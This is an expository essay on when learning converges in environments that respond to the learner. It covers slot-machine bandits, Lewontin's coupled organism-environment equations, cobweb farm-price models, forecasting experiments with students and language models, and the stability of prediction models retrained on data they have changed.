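# Strategies and environments that change each other: when does improvement converge?

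## Learning a fixed world and learning a world that responds

Trial and error, keeping what works and dropping what fails, is the simplest way to improve a strategy. How well it works depends on how the trials affect the world. A walker who wants to ford a river can probe the bed with a pole, and a hundred soundings give a better picture than ten, because probing does not make the river deeper. A card player who studies an opponent's habits has a harder problem. Ten hands may show that the opponent folds to large bets. But if the player then bets large on every hand, the opponent will notice and stop folding, and the ten hands will no longer be a guide to how the opponent plays.

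Norbert Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, drew this distinction between the research physicist and the chess player. The physicist can repeat an experiment for years without fear that nature will discover his methods and change its behaviour, so one good day can make up for many bad ones. The chess player's results depend on his worst moments, because his opponent is ready to punish any mistake. Wiener thought that scientists were easily duped by opponents like the chess player's because they were used to working with nature.

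The try-and-keep rule assumes that past success predicts future success, which is often true. Hübler and Pines (1993), in *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, explicitly base their simulated predictors on this assumption, and the predictors follow the rule exactly. At random moments, more often when its errors are large, a predictor changes one of its settings and runs a trial. If the error has gone up in the second half of the trial, it restores the old setting. Philosophers including Charles Sanders Peirce and Hans Reichenbach have also argued that persistent inquiry of this general sort converges.

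### Two slot machines

Suppose slot machine A pays one coin on 60% of pulls and machine B on 50%, that these rates never change, and that a gambler knows neither of them. She keeps a running average for each machine and updates it after that machine's nth pull:

new average = old average + (payout − old average) / n

If A has paid on 7 of its first 10 pulls, its average is 0.70. A loss on the 11th pull lowers the average to about 0.64, while a loss on the 1,001st would hardly change it.

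The error shrinks because every pull of A draws on the same 60% rate, so early pulls remain evidence about later ones, and because the pulls are independent, so lucky and unlucky runs tend to cancel. The typical error of an average over n pulls is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. For A, this is about 0.15 after 10 pulls, 0.05 after 100 and 0.015 after 1,000. Slivkins, in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), uses Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees that the chance of the average missing the true rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Our two machines differ by 0.10, so the gambler ranks them correctly whenever both averages are within 0.05 of the true rates. After 1,000 pulls of a machine, the chance that its average is off by 0.05 or more is under 1.4%.

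Even in this easiest case, the rule needs an amendment. If she tries each machine once and then always pulls the one with the higher average, there is a one in five chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A loses its only trial while B pays. A's average then stays at 0 and B's can never fall to 0, so she plays the worse machine forever.

So she has to keep trying the machine that looks worse. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple rule for this, called UCB1. She pulls the machine with the highest value of average + √(2 ln t / n), where t counts all pulls so far and n the pulls of that machine. Suppose that after 200 pulls, 150 on A and 50 on B, the averages are 0.60 and 0.50. The square-root term, a bonus for machines she has tried less, is then 0.27 for A and 0.46 for B. B has the higher total, 0.96 against 0.87, so she pulls it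 again. As B's count rises, its bonus falls, and she goes back to A. Her expected loss, compared with pulling A from the start, grows only as the logarithm of the number of pulls.

### Lewontin's added letter

All of this arithmetic needs payout rates that stay put whatever the gambler does. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin found the same condition hidden in the usual picture of evolution, and in 1983 he wrote it out as equations. His essay, *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983), later became a chapter of a book with Richard Levins. The usual picture, in which organisms adapt to surroundings that go their own way, looks like this:

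dO/dt = f(O, E)
dE/dt = g(E)

O is the state of the organism (the traits of a species, say), E is the state of its environment, and t is time, so dO/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which the two change. The function f gives the evolutionary change in an organism of type O under conditions E; O appears inside it because different species respond differently to the same conditions. The function g gives the change in the environment, and it depends on E alone. Lewontin's replacement keeps the equation for the organism and adds one letter to the other:

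dO/dt = f(O, E)
dE/dt = g(O, E)

If the environment follows g(E), a biologist can work out its whole future without considering the organism, then use f to work out how the organism follows. If it follows g(O, E), she has to solve both equations together. Levins and Lewontin conclude that cause and effect no longer separate neatly, because the organism evolves to solve a problem that it set itself and changes the problem by evolving.

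A simple example shows how the environment's response affects the outcome. Let O and E be single numbers that start at 0 and 1, and let the organism move towards the value the environment favours at a speed equal to the remaining gap, so that f = E − O. If E stays at 1, O approaches 1. If E instead moves away at half the organism's speed, so that g = ½(E − O), the gap still closes, but both numbers approach 2, a value neither would have reached alone. If E moves away at the organism's full speed, so that g = E − O, the gap never closes, and after ten units of time O has reached 10 and E has reached 11. The two can therefore settle even when the environment responds, depending on how strong the response is.

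In nature, for example, beavers build dams and live in the resulting ponds. White pines in New England, which Levins and Lewontin also mention, cast such dense shade that their own seedlings die under them, and hardwoods replace the pines.

*Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry* (Fromhage and Houston, 2022) objects to treating organism and environment so alike, and defends the biologist George Williams's principle that organisms adapt to their environments and never the reverse. Natural selection pushes a beaver towards traits that raise its fitness, but no comparable process pushes a pond towards being good at anything. This seems right about ponds. The equations still hold, since g(O, E) requires only that the organism influence the environment, but the objection identifies a difference that matters for learning, which is that a parasite population changes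 in the direction that defeats its host, whereas a pond dammed by beavers just changes. Levins and Lewontin cite predator and prey as the existing model for their coupled equations, and in that case each side's environment is another adapting organism.

*Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) reports that Lewontin granted that modern biology could not have made its progress without first separating organism from environment. His coupled equations later inspired niche construction theory, the study of how organisms alter the conditions under which they evolve.

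### Four kinds of environment

The slot machines can illustrate the difference between the cases. In a **fixed environment**, the rules and the state do not depend on the gambler's strategy, and her averages approach the true values.

In a **drifting environment**, the world changes independently of what the learner does. Suppose the casino's owner rolls dice each night to nudge the payout rates up or down, regardless of who played what. A long memory now includes outdated results, while a short one holds too few results to average out luck. Hübler and Pines derive a best memory length between the two, which increases with the noise in the observations and decreases with the speed of the drift. The gambler never reaches a final estimate, but she can keep up if the drift is slow. Lewontin's g(E) covers this case, and also the fixed one if g is zero.

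A **responding environment** changes because of the strategy in use, as g(O, E) describes. Suppose machine A pays 80% of the time if the gambler didn't play it on the previous pull and 40% of the time if she did, while machine B always pays 50% of the time. Always playing A earns about 0.4 coins a pull, always playing B earns 0.5, and alternating between them earns 0.65. A gambler who keeps only one average per machine cannot represent the advantage of alternating.

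She can fix this by keeping separate averages for "A after a rest" and "A just played". Each average is then as steady as the rates in the original example, and the old methods work again. The machine responds to her by a fixed rule, so she can treat machine and rule together as one larger fixed world. Computer scientists call the general form a Markov decision process, which is a set of situations with fixed probabilities for what each action earns and which situation comes next. People can also respond by a fixed rule. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for repeated games, cooperates on the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This rule stays the same whatever the other player does, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that ordinary single-learner methods suffice against opponents who are not learning.

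The larger world can contain many situations, though. If a payout depended on which of the two machines she chose on each of the last ten pulls, the notebook would need to cover 1,024 situations.

An **innovating environment** can produce responses it has never made before. If the owner watches the gambler play, he can change the resting period when she starts alternating, then swap the machines overnight when she learns the new period. After that, he can respond in a way that neither of them has thought of yet. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that adapt to one another, uses notation that distinguishes this case from those in which one fixed mechanism carries the whole system from each state to the next. In an innovating environment, the mechanism changes as well, and the system may keep producing novelty without approaching any endpoint.

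A rule helps the gambler only if the situations it covers recur often enough for her to average over them, and they don't if the owner never repeats himself. This holds even if an innovating environment is only a responding one with a very long rule, as one could argue on the grounds that the owner is a physical system obeying fixed laws.

Real environments usually change partly on their own and partly in response to the organisms in them. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) writes the rate of environmental change as a sum, g(e) + h(x, φ), where g is the change that the non-living surroundings (e) undergo on their own and h is the change caused by organisms with genetic make-up x and traits φ. For example, rain and the beavers' dam both raise the water level of a beaver pond.

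### What it would mean to settle

**Convergence** means that a process approaches one strategy, belief or average and stays close to it, so a claim of convergence should specify which of these converges. For the gambler with fixed machines, the strategy converges when she ends up pulling A on almost every turn, and the belief converges when her estimate of A's rate approaches 0.60. An average can converge even when the behaviour does not. A footballer who alternates penalties between left and right never settles on a side, but his share of left-hand shots approaches one half.

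A learner can also settle on a bad strategy. The unlucky gambler who gave up on A after one pull has a stable strategy and a stable belief that A never pays, but the strategy is bad and the belief is wrong. Convergence in a mathematical theorem may not mean that a population settles at all. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026) proves that a random model of populations that slowly modify their own environment converges to a deterministic model, in which subpopulations still emerge and die out.

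A **fixed point** is a strategy or forecast that the learner would choose again after seeing the world's response to it. If a forecast of twenty minutes for the coast road attracts just enough drivers to make the trip take twenty minutes, the forecaster has no reason to revise it. A learner can also bring its strategy and its environment into line by changing the conditions it faces instead of the strategy. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* gives the example of *Anolis* lizards, which seek out warm spots when the air is cold. This partly relieves the pressure to evolve bodies that tolerate cold.

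A **best response** is the strategy that does best against what the other side is doing now. If a striker always shoots left, for example, the goalkeeper's best response is to always cover that side. A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep right, and also if both keep left. Knowing that equilibria exist is therefore not enough to predict which one a given pair of learners will reach, or whether they will reach one at all.

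**Regret** is how much more a player would have earned from the same events by always taking the best single action. With the fixed machines, a gambler who spends 100 of her 1,000 pulls on B has an expected regret of 10 coins. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) covers both this fixed-rate problem and an adversarial version, in which the payouts can be any sequence. Even in the adversarial version, a player who randomises well can bring her average regret per round towards zero.

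This is, in a sense, convergence in a hostile world, but the definition of regret assumes that events would have been the same had she acted otherwise. That assumption fails for the machine that needs rest. A gambler who plays B a hundred times earns about 50 coins while A stands rested, ready to pay at 80%. On the events as they occurred, A would have earned her 80, so her regret is 30. Had she actually played A a hundred times, she would have earned only about 40. Similarly, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) that pseudo-regret, a common variant, has no natural interpretation unless the adversary is oblivious, meaning that he sets the payouts without regard to the player's moves.

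When two sides keep adjusting to each other and neither settles, the chase can still take different forms. It can repeat itself. Take dO/dt = E and dE/dt = −O, with O starting at 0 and E at 1: the pair travels round a circle and is back where it began after about 6.3 units of time, however hard each side has been working. It can be irregular, as when Hübler and Pines let two of their predictors model and control the same environment and got chaos from the usual learning strategies. (With a new learning strategy, one predictor led and the other followed, for a while.)

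Changes can also accumulate. In Levins and Lewontin's account of the sea lion, a land carnivore made slight use of the water. Small changes in its body made the water a larger part of its life, which favoured further changes, until the animal had flippers. Changes also accumulate in the toy chase at full speed, where O climbs from 0 to 10, although the organism is no nearer to its target than at the start. Biologists' Red Queen hypothesis, that a species must keep evolving just to hold its place, describes something similar. From inside the contest, it can be hard to tell cycling from accumulation, because recent gains keep disappearing in both. Telling them apart requires a test that stays the same while both sides change.

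## Farmers whose price forecasts change the price

A farm market is one of the simplest responding environments. Farmers decide in spring how much to plant based on the price they expect in autumn. If most of them expect a high price, they plant a lot, the harvest is large and the price comes out low. A farmer who grows a ten-thousandth of the crop can plant whatever he likes without moving the price, so it seems to him to change on its own. But farmers move the price together, because they watch the same prices and draw similar conclusions from them.

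Economists call the standard account of such markets the cobweb model, after the pattern that successive prices trace on a supply-and-demand diagram. *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability and Price Expectations*, a history of the idea, cites the agricultural economist Mordecai Ezekiel, who dated the model to 1930, when Umberto Ricci in Italy, Jan Tinbergen in the Netherlands and Henry Schultz in the United States apparently worked it out independently.

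### Last year's price as a forecast

Suppose that buyers take Q = 100 − 2P units of a crop at price P, and that farmers who expect a price F harvest Q = 10 + F units. The crop spoils if nobody buys it, so the price has to make the two quantities equal:

100 − 2P = 10 + F, which gives P = 45 − 0.5F

If the farmers expect a price of 30, the price is 30. This is the fixed point, which economists call the equilibrium price. Suppose the farmers don't know this and expect last year's price, which was 40. They harvest 50 units, which sell for 25 each. The next year they expect 25, harvest 35 units and sell them for 32.5 each. The next two prices are 28.75 and about 30.6. Each year's error is half the size of the last and has the opposite sign, so both the price and the forecast converge to 30.

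Suppose the farmers react more strongly, with a harvest of Q = −50 + 3F. The price is then P = 75 − 1.5F, and the fixed point is still 30. The farmers start with an expected price of 32, much closer to the fixed point than before. The actual price is 27 in the first year, then 34.5, then 23.25, and the error grows by half every year.

The price swings can't grow forever, because the straight supply and demand lines stop at zero. Two harvests later the price is about 14.8, and at that expected price the supply rule gives a negative crop. Farmers therefore plant nothing, and the price rises to 50, where the last buyer drops out. Everyone then plants for a price of 50, the harvest is 100 units, and the price falls to zero. The next year nobody plants, and from then on the market alternates between no crop and a worthless glut, although neither the buyers' demand nor the farmers' costs have changed.

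The general case needs only the two slopes. If demand is Q = a − bP and supply is Q = c + dF, then

P = (a − c)/b − (d/b)F

The feedback strength is β = −d/b. When the average forecast rises by one coin, the price falls by d/b coins. If everyone expects last year's price, the distance from the fixed point P* follows

this year's price − P* = β × (last year's price − P*)

and after t years the original distance has been multiplied by β^t. The price converges if β lies strictly between −1 and 1. It diverges if β lies outside that range, and at exactly −1 it repeats the same two values. Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, sorted markets into these three cases, which he called convergent, divergent and continuous fluctuation, and extended the analysis to crops that take two or three periods to respond. The recursion also holds for positive β, where a higher forecast raises the price, except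 that the error then keeps its sign instead of alternating. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives the same recursion for prediction models whose operators keep retraining them on data that the models have changed.

### Moving part of the way

The farmers in the second market overreact, so an obvious remedy is for them to react less. Suppose they move their forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest price:

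new forecast = old forecast + 0.2 × (latest price − old forecast)

The farmers first forecast 32, and the price comes out at 27, as before. Their next forecast is 31 instead of 27, and the price is 28.5. The next two forecasts are 30.5 and 30.25. In the same market that had swung between a glut and no supply, the error now halves every year.

For a step of size s, the error is multiplied each year by

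1 − s(1 − β)

With s = 0.2 and β = −1.5, this is 1 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. A step of 0.4 makes it zero, and the forecast goes from 32 to 30 in a single year. A step above 0.8 is too large and the forecast diverges again. However strong the negative feedback is, some step is small enough. The farmers don't even need to know the feedback strength in advance, since the running average from the slot machines takes steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and these eventually become small enough for any negative β. (If the feedback is very strong, the first few years may be wild.)

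This remedy fails when positive feedback is stronger than 1. Take an asset that people buy because they expect its price to rise, with P = 1.5F − 15. The fixed point is again 30. Traders who expect 32 see a price of 33. The latest price is above their forecast and the fixed point is below it, so every step towards the latest price takes them further from 30. With a step of 0.2, the next forecast is 32.2. The error grows by 10% a period, instead of 50% with a full step, and a smaller step would slow the growth but not stop it. In the formula, 1 − β is now negative, so the multiplier exceeds 1 for every positive s. To get back to 30, the traders would have to move their forecast away from the latest price, which nobody would do without already knowing how the market worked.

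If people move their forecasts all the way to the latest price, the forecasts converge only when β is between −1 and 1. If they adjust slowly, β only has to be below 1.

### Forecasts that come true

Farmers who expect last year's price make a mistake they could notice. In the first market they expect 40 and get 25, then expect 25 and get 32.5. Their forecasts alternate between too high and too low, so a farmer who noticed this could profit by planting more whenever the others planted less. In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed the **rational expectations** hypothesis, under which people's forecasts equal, on average, what the correct model of the market predicts, so their errors contain no such pattern. If the weather randomly affects each harvest, everyone forecasts 30 and the price varies randomly around 30.

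This describes the fixed point but does not explain how anyone gets there. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Spirits* that the hypothesis assumes participants know the pricing equation and also know and coordinate on one another's expectations. The second requirement seems to me harder to meet.

A farmer who can solve two equations can quickly find 30, but 30 is the best forecast only if the others forecast 30 too. If the others in the second market expect 32 on average, the price will be 27, so he should forecast 27. If he thinks the others have all reasoned the same way and will also forecast 27, he should forecast 34.5.

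Evans, Gibbs and McGough (2022), in *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast*, call these steps levels of reasoning. A level-0 forecaster uses some obvious number, such as a recent price, a level-1 forecaster assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and so on. The prices the farmer works out in his head (32, 27, 34.5, 23.25) are the same as those in the divergent market, but he gets through them in one evening instead of several years. Pure reasoning therefore leads a group to the fixed point only if β is between −1 and 1, while many kinds of slow learning from past prices lead there whenever β is below 1, even if negative feedback is strong.

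Seven years before Muth, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a correct public forecast must exist. A public forecast can defeat itself. If a ministry announces that the price will be 40, farmers plant for 40, and the price turns out different. *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) showed that not every public forecast has to fail this way.

Suppose the ministry forecasts a single price that always lies between 0 and 50, and let R(F) be the price that results when it publishes F. If it publishes 0, the resulting price is 0 or higher, so R(F) − F is at least zero. If it publishes 50, the resulting price is 50 or lower, so R(F) − F is at most zero. If R is also continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the price jump, then R(F) − F must equal zero for some F from 0 to 50, and the resulting price matches that forecast. For several prices at once,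 the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

If the price doesn't change continuously with the forecast, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose banks lend money for planting only if the official forecast is at least 30, and the price is 20 when they lend and 40 when they don't. Then any forecast of 30 or more produces a price of 20, and any forecast below 30 produces a price of 40, so neither comes true. When many farmers each have a slightly different cut-off, the jumps tend to smooth out, so continuity is a reasonable assumption for a large market but less so for one with a few big lenders.

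The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone will find it by trial and error. In the second market, a ministry that published 30 every spring would be right every autumn, but one that published last year's price would end up alternating between 0 and 50.

### Six students and a price

Field data make it hard to tell how farmers forecast. Ezekiel himself included a section headed "Not all commodity cycles cobwebs", and Larson (1967) wrote that criticism of the model's supply curve had grown sharper since economists introduced it. Economists still have not settled whether observed price cycles come from systematic forecasting errors or from the accumulated effect of unpredictable shocks. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the price equation and so knows the fixed point and the feedback strength exactly.

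The best-known experiment of this kind is Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*. The group's earlier working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), gives the design in full. In 2003, 78 participants, mostly economics students in Amsterdam, formed 13 markets of six people. For 50 rounds, each of them forecast the next price. In six markets, the price followed a cobweb rule with negative feedback:

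price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise

In the other seven, it followed a rule for a speculative asset, with positive feedback:

price = 20/21 × (3 + average forecast) + noise

Both rules have their fixed point at 60, and their feedback strengths are −0.95 and +0.95. The noise was small, with a standard deviation of half a unit. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the equations or the other participants' forecasts. Only the sign of the feedback differed between the two markets. In earlier experiments by the same research group, people in asset markets forecast two periods ahead and people in cobweb markets only one, so nobody could tell whether the sign or the forecast horizon was responsible for the results.

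Under negative feedback, prices swung widely for a few rounds and then stayed close to 60, in most groups well before round ten. Later odd forecasts by single participants did not destabilize the market. Under positive feedback, participants usually agreed with one another after a single round, but on the wrong price. Most of these markets oscillated slowly around 60 with shrinking swings. In two of them, the price hovered above 60 and showed no clear sign of convergence by the end.

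Nevertheless, participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and the reward fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 7. If all six people in a positive-feedback market expect 80, the price is about 79, and each of them earns 98% of the maximum. In a negative-feedback market, the same forecasts lead to a price of about 41, and they earn nothing. A shared mistake loses few points under positive feedback, so people who keep what works have little reason to correct it.

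Forecasters who simply expected the last price would converge equally slowly under negative and positive feedback. Their error would shrink by one part in 21 per round, leaving 61% of it after ten rounds. Partial adjustment may explain why the negative-feedback markets converged faster. Under negative feedback, the forecast and the price lie on opposite sides of 60 at nearly equal distances, so a group that moves halfway from one to the other lands almost exactly on 60. Under positive feedback, both lie on the same side, and moving halfway leaves about 98% of the error. A running average is even slower under positive feedback. With a feedback strength of 0.95, it would leave more than two thirds of the initial error after a thousand rounds.

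The participants also forecast differently in the two settings. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that people under positive feedback extended the latest price change by a factor of 0.67 on average, so a rise of three units added about two to the next forecast. Under negative feedback the factor was zero. Following a trend helps people forecast accurately when everyone else follows it and the price moves with the forecasts, but in a cobweb market a trend that everyone follows reverses immediately.

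### Beyond the threshold

Both feedback strengths in the Amsterdam experiment lie inside the range where even naive forecasters eventually converge, so the experiment tested how quickly they do. Bao and Duffy tested feedback outside that range, at strengths where slow learning should still reach the fixed point but pure reasoning should not. Some of their markets stabilised and others didn't, and the price paths looked like a mixture of the two processes.

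Evans and his co-authors followed with 372 participants in 62 markets and gave them the actual supply and demand equations. They used feedback strengths of −0.9, 0.5 and −2, and counted how often the price was within three units of the fixed point. These are the shares before any announced change in the market:

| Rounds | β = −0.9 | β = 0.5 | β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 76% | 48% | 26% |
| 6–10 | 97% | 88% | 48% |
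| 11–19 | 96% | 94% | 73% |

The markets at −2 never met the experimenters' standard for convergence, which was 85% of rounds. But they were getting closer to the fixed point, whereas they would have diverged if everyone had expected the last price to repeat. This is roughly what one would expect from people who know the equations, can't rely on each other to use them, and learn to take smaller steps.

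In some rounds, Evans and colleagues announced a change to the price equation that moved the fixed point. Participants who reasoned several levels deep often made large errors at that moment, because many of the others had barely reacted to the news. Some of these deep reasoners reasoned less deeply in later rounds, which was the right response to the other participants in the market.

Researchers have since replaced the students with language models, the programs behind chatbots. In the rerun by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, negative-feedback markets of six GPT-4 forecasters settled at the fixed point in about 10 to 15 rounds, and markets of the older GPT-3.5 took about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow price swings, while GPT-4 quickly reached a steady price slightly above 60. These results depended on how much of their earlier reasoning the models had access to.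 GPT-4 markets with access to only one previous message failed to converge under either kind of feedback.

Saxena and his co-authors used 15 newer models in an asset market with a feedback strength of 0.95, where forecasters had to look two periods ahead. In this market, the price may not settle even if expectations are perfectly rational. If everyone expects the gap between the price and 60 to grow at the interest rate of 5% a period, it does, and the price keeps rising until something stops it. Economists call this a rational bubble.

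The models' own bubbles did not fit that description. Some models coordinated on 60, others drove the price to several times that value, and markets that mixed different models could do either in different runs under identical conditions. Saxena and colleagues found that some of the more capable models, which forecast the fundamental value in markets made up only of their own kind, switched to following trends when they shared a market with trend-followers. Switching is a best response, since a forecast of 60 earns nothing while the price is at 200. It can raise the forecaster's profits while making the market more volatile, so adding better forecasters need not bring the price closer to the fixed point.

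Weakening the feedback itself is more promising. Evans, Hommes and colleagues varied how far ahead participants in an asset market had to forecast. An investor who plans to sell next year cares mostly about next year's price. One who plans to sell in ten years also collects ten years of dividends and, at 5% interest, discounts the expected sale price to about 61% of its face value. The price forecast therefore has less influence on what the long-term investor will pay today. Prices strayed far from the fixed point for long periods when all participants forecast over short horizons, but converged when even a modest share forecast over long ones.

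## Prediction models retrained on data they have changed

A single large website can change the data it learns from, whereas the farmers could move the price only together. Hardt gives the example of a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The site displays videos with long predicted watch times more prominently, so visitors watch them for longer, and the recorded times become data for the next version of the model. Suppose visitors watch a video for 2 minutes because of its content, plus 0.6 minutes for every minute the site predicts. If the site predicts 3 minutes, they watch for 3.8. After retraining, the model predicts 3.8 minutes, and visitors watch for 4.28. With repeated retraining, prediction and outcome approach a fixed point of 5 minutes, as in the farm market with mild feedback.

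In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt developed a general theory of such situations, which they called **performative prediction**, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. They write θ for a model's parameters, the list of numbers that can be adjusted. A distribution map D(θ) replaces the farmers' price equation and gives the data that people produce while model θ is in use. Retraining means fitting a new model to those data, putting it into use, and repeating.

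Acting on a prediction can make it less likely or more likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both effects with hospital models. One model predicts which patients will soon be back after discharge. Staff follow up the high-risk patients, and some of them then stay well, contrary to the prediction. Another model predicts which patients will die. A high prediction can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. A hospital's data also drift for outside reasons, such as an ageing population. Retraining is a sensible response to slow drift, but when the model itself changes the data, each retraining changes them again.

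### Stable and optimal models

Engineers score a model by its average loss, which is some measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. When the model affects the data, there are two ways to define the best one:

θ is **stable** if: loss of θ on D(θ) ≤ loss of θ′ on D(θ), for every other model θ′

θ is **optimal** if: loss of θ on D(θ) ≤ loss of θ′ on D(θ′), for every other model θ′

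A stable model is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model's effect on people is counted. The test for stability compares a model with alternatives using only the data people produced in response to that model. Like the definition of regret, it assumes that events would have been the same if an alternative had been used.

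In the video example so far, 5 minutes is both stable and optimal. But suppose that prominent display also attracts casual visitors, whose watch times vary more, so that the variance of watch times is 0.4 times the prediction. For a prediction of h minutes, the average squared error is then

(2 − 0.4h)² + 0.4h

The first term comes from predicting the wrong average, and the second from variation around the true average. A prediction of 5 minutes has an error of 2, all of it from variation. The lowest possible error is 1.75, at a prediction of 3.75 minutes. Visitors then watch for 4.25 minutes on average, so the prediction is half a minute too low, but the total error is smaller because fewer casual visitors come, which reduces the variation. An engineer who retrained this model would raise its prediction to 4.25, and further retraining would move it back towards 5.

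In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) relate the two definitions to game theory. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, and an optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first, taking the other's response into account.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that stable models can be much worse than optimal ones. For example, a bank might charge higher interest to borrowers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. In an extreme version, the true default probability always equals the bank's prediction, p. Every prediction is then stable, and the average squared error is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the bank predicts 50%.

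Predicting a 0% or a 100% chance of default is optimal because both predictions have zero error, even though every borrower repays at 0% and every borrower defaults at 100%. The loss measures only accuracy, so a hospital model whose predictions of death always came true would also score perfectly.

### How strong the response can be

Perdomo and his co-authors proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

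sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

**Sensitivity** is how far the data can move, measured by the earth mover's distance, when the parameters move by one unit. If the old and new data were heaps of sand, this distance would be the smallest possible average distance the sand must be carried to turn one heap into the other. **Smoothness** is how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, so a larger number means a less smooth loss. **Curvature** is how quickly the slope grows as the parameters move away from their best values. When curvature is high, a small change in the slope moves those best values only slightly.

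If two models' parameters are one unit apart, the data they produce differ by at most the sensitivity. This difference changes the slope of the loss, at any given parameter values, by at most sensitivity × smoothness. The retrained parameters lie where the slope is zero, and the slope changes by at least the curvature for every unit they move. The two retrained models are therefore at most sensitivity × smoothness / curvature apart. If this ratio is 0.6, each round of retraining removes at least 40% of the distance between any two models, including the distance between the current model and the stable one.

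With squared error and a single predicted number, smoothness and curvature are both 2 and cancel out, so the ratio is the absolute value of the feedback strength, which is 0.6 for the video. The condition does not depend on the sign of the feedback, so it excludes the farm market, with its feedback strength of −1.5, even though farmers could stabilise that market by moving their forecasts in small steps.

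Retraining can diverge if any part of the condition fails, and in practice the parts often fail. The curvature requirement applies to every data point separately. Suppose a model predicts watch time from a video's length and its age, with a weight for each. A single recorded view constrains only one combination of the two weights, so an engineer can raise one and lower the other without changing the loss on that view, which means the loss has no curvature in that direction. For this reason, the two most common losses in machine learning, squared error and the logarithmic loss for yes-or-no outcomes, fail the requirement unless the engineer adds an extra term.

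Sensitivity can also be infinite when decisions depend on a threshold. Public schools in Wisconsin assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and researchers have found a jump in graduation rates at that point. Doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold. In both cases, a tiny change in the model can move someone across the threshold and change whether they get help or treatment.

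### Alternating between 0 and 1

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses an example from the 2020 paper in which the outcome depends on a threshold. A model predicts a number from 0 to 1, and its loss is squared error. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. No prediction is stable, just as no price forecast was correct when the banks' lending depended on a cut-off.

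One engineer retrains on the latest outcome only, and another on all past outcomes, which for squared error means predicting their average. Both start at 0:

| Round | Latest only: prediction | Loss | All past data: prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

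The first engineer is as wrong as possible in every round. The second gets the same outcomes, alternating between 1 and 0, but her predictions approach 1/2 and her loss approaches 0.25. No single prediction does better, because any prediction above 1/2 produces an outcome of 0, any prediction below 1/2 produces an outcome of 1, and the loss is above 0.25 in both cases.

A prediction of exactly 1/2 is therefore optimal but not stable. If the second engineer settled on it, every new outcome would be 1, and retraining on those outcomes would move her prediction away from 1/2. Her method works because her predictions cross the threshold by smaller and smaller amounts, so they converge even though the outcome keeps changing.

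### Mixtures of models

No single prediction is stable here, but a random choice among several can be. In such a **mixture**, the operator draws a model at random from a list each time, and people respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produced. The second engineer's predictions are approximately a stable mixture. Half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best single prediction is 1/2, and its loss of 0.25 is about the same as hers. The first engineer's mixture of 0 and 1 produces the same outcomes but has a loss of 1, so it is not stable.

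The two engineers differ in their regret. His is 0.75 per round, while hers shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a learner's average regret approaches zero on any sequence of data, then a uniform mixture of all the models it has used approaches stability. On average, a rival model could beat the mixture by no more than the regret per round. The standard bound on the second engineer's regret per round is (1 + ln T)/T after T rounds, which is about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. Her actual regret at that point is about 0.003.

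The proof is short because stability of a mixture makes the same comparison as regret, but on expected data instead of the data that arrived. The two can differ only through random variation in the data, which averages out. The theorem requires bounded losses and a learner whose regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who reacts to its choices. It doesn't limit how strongly people respond, and their response may jump at thresholds.

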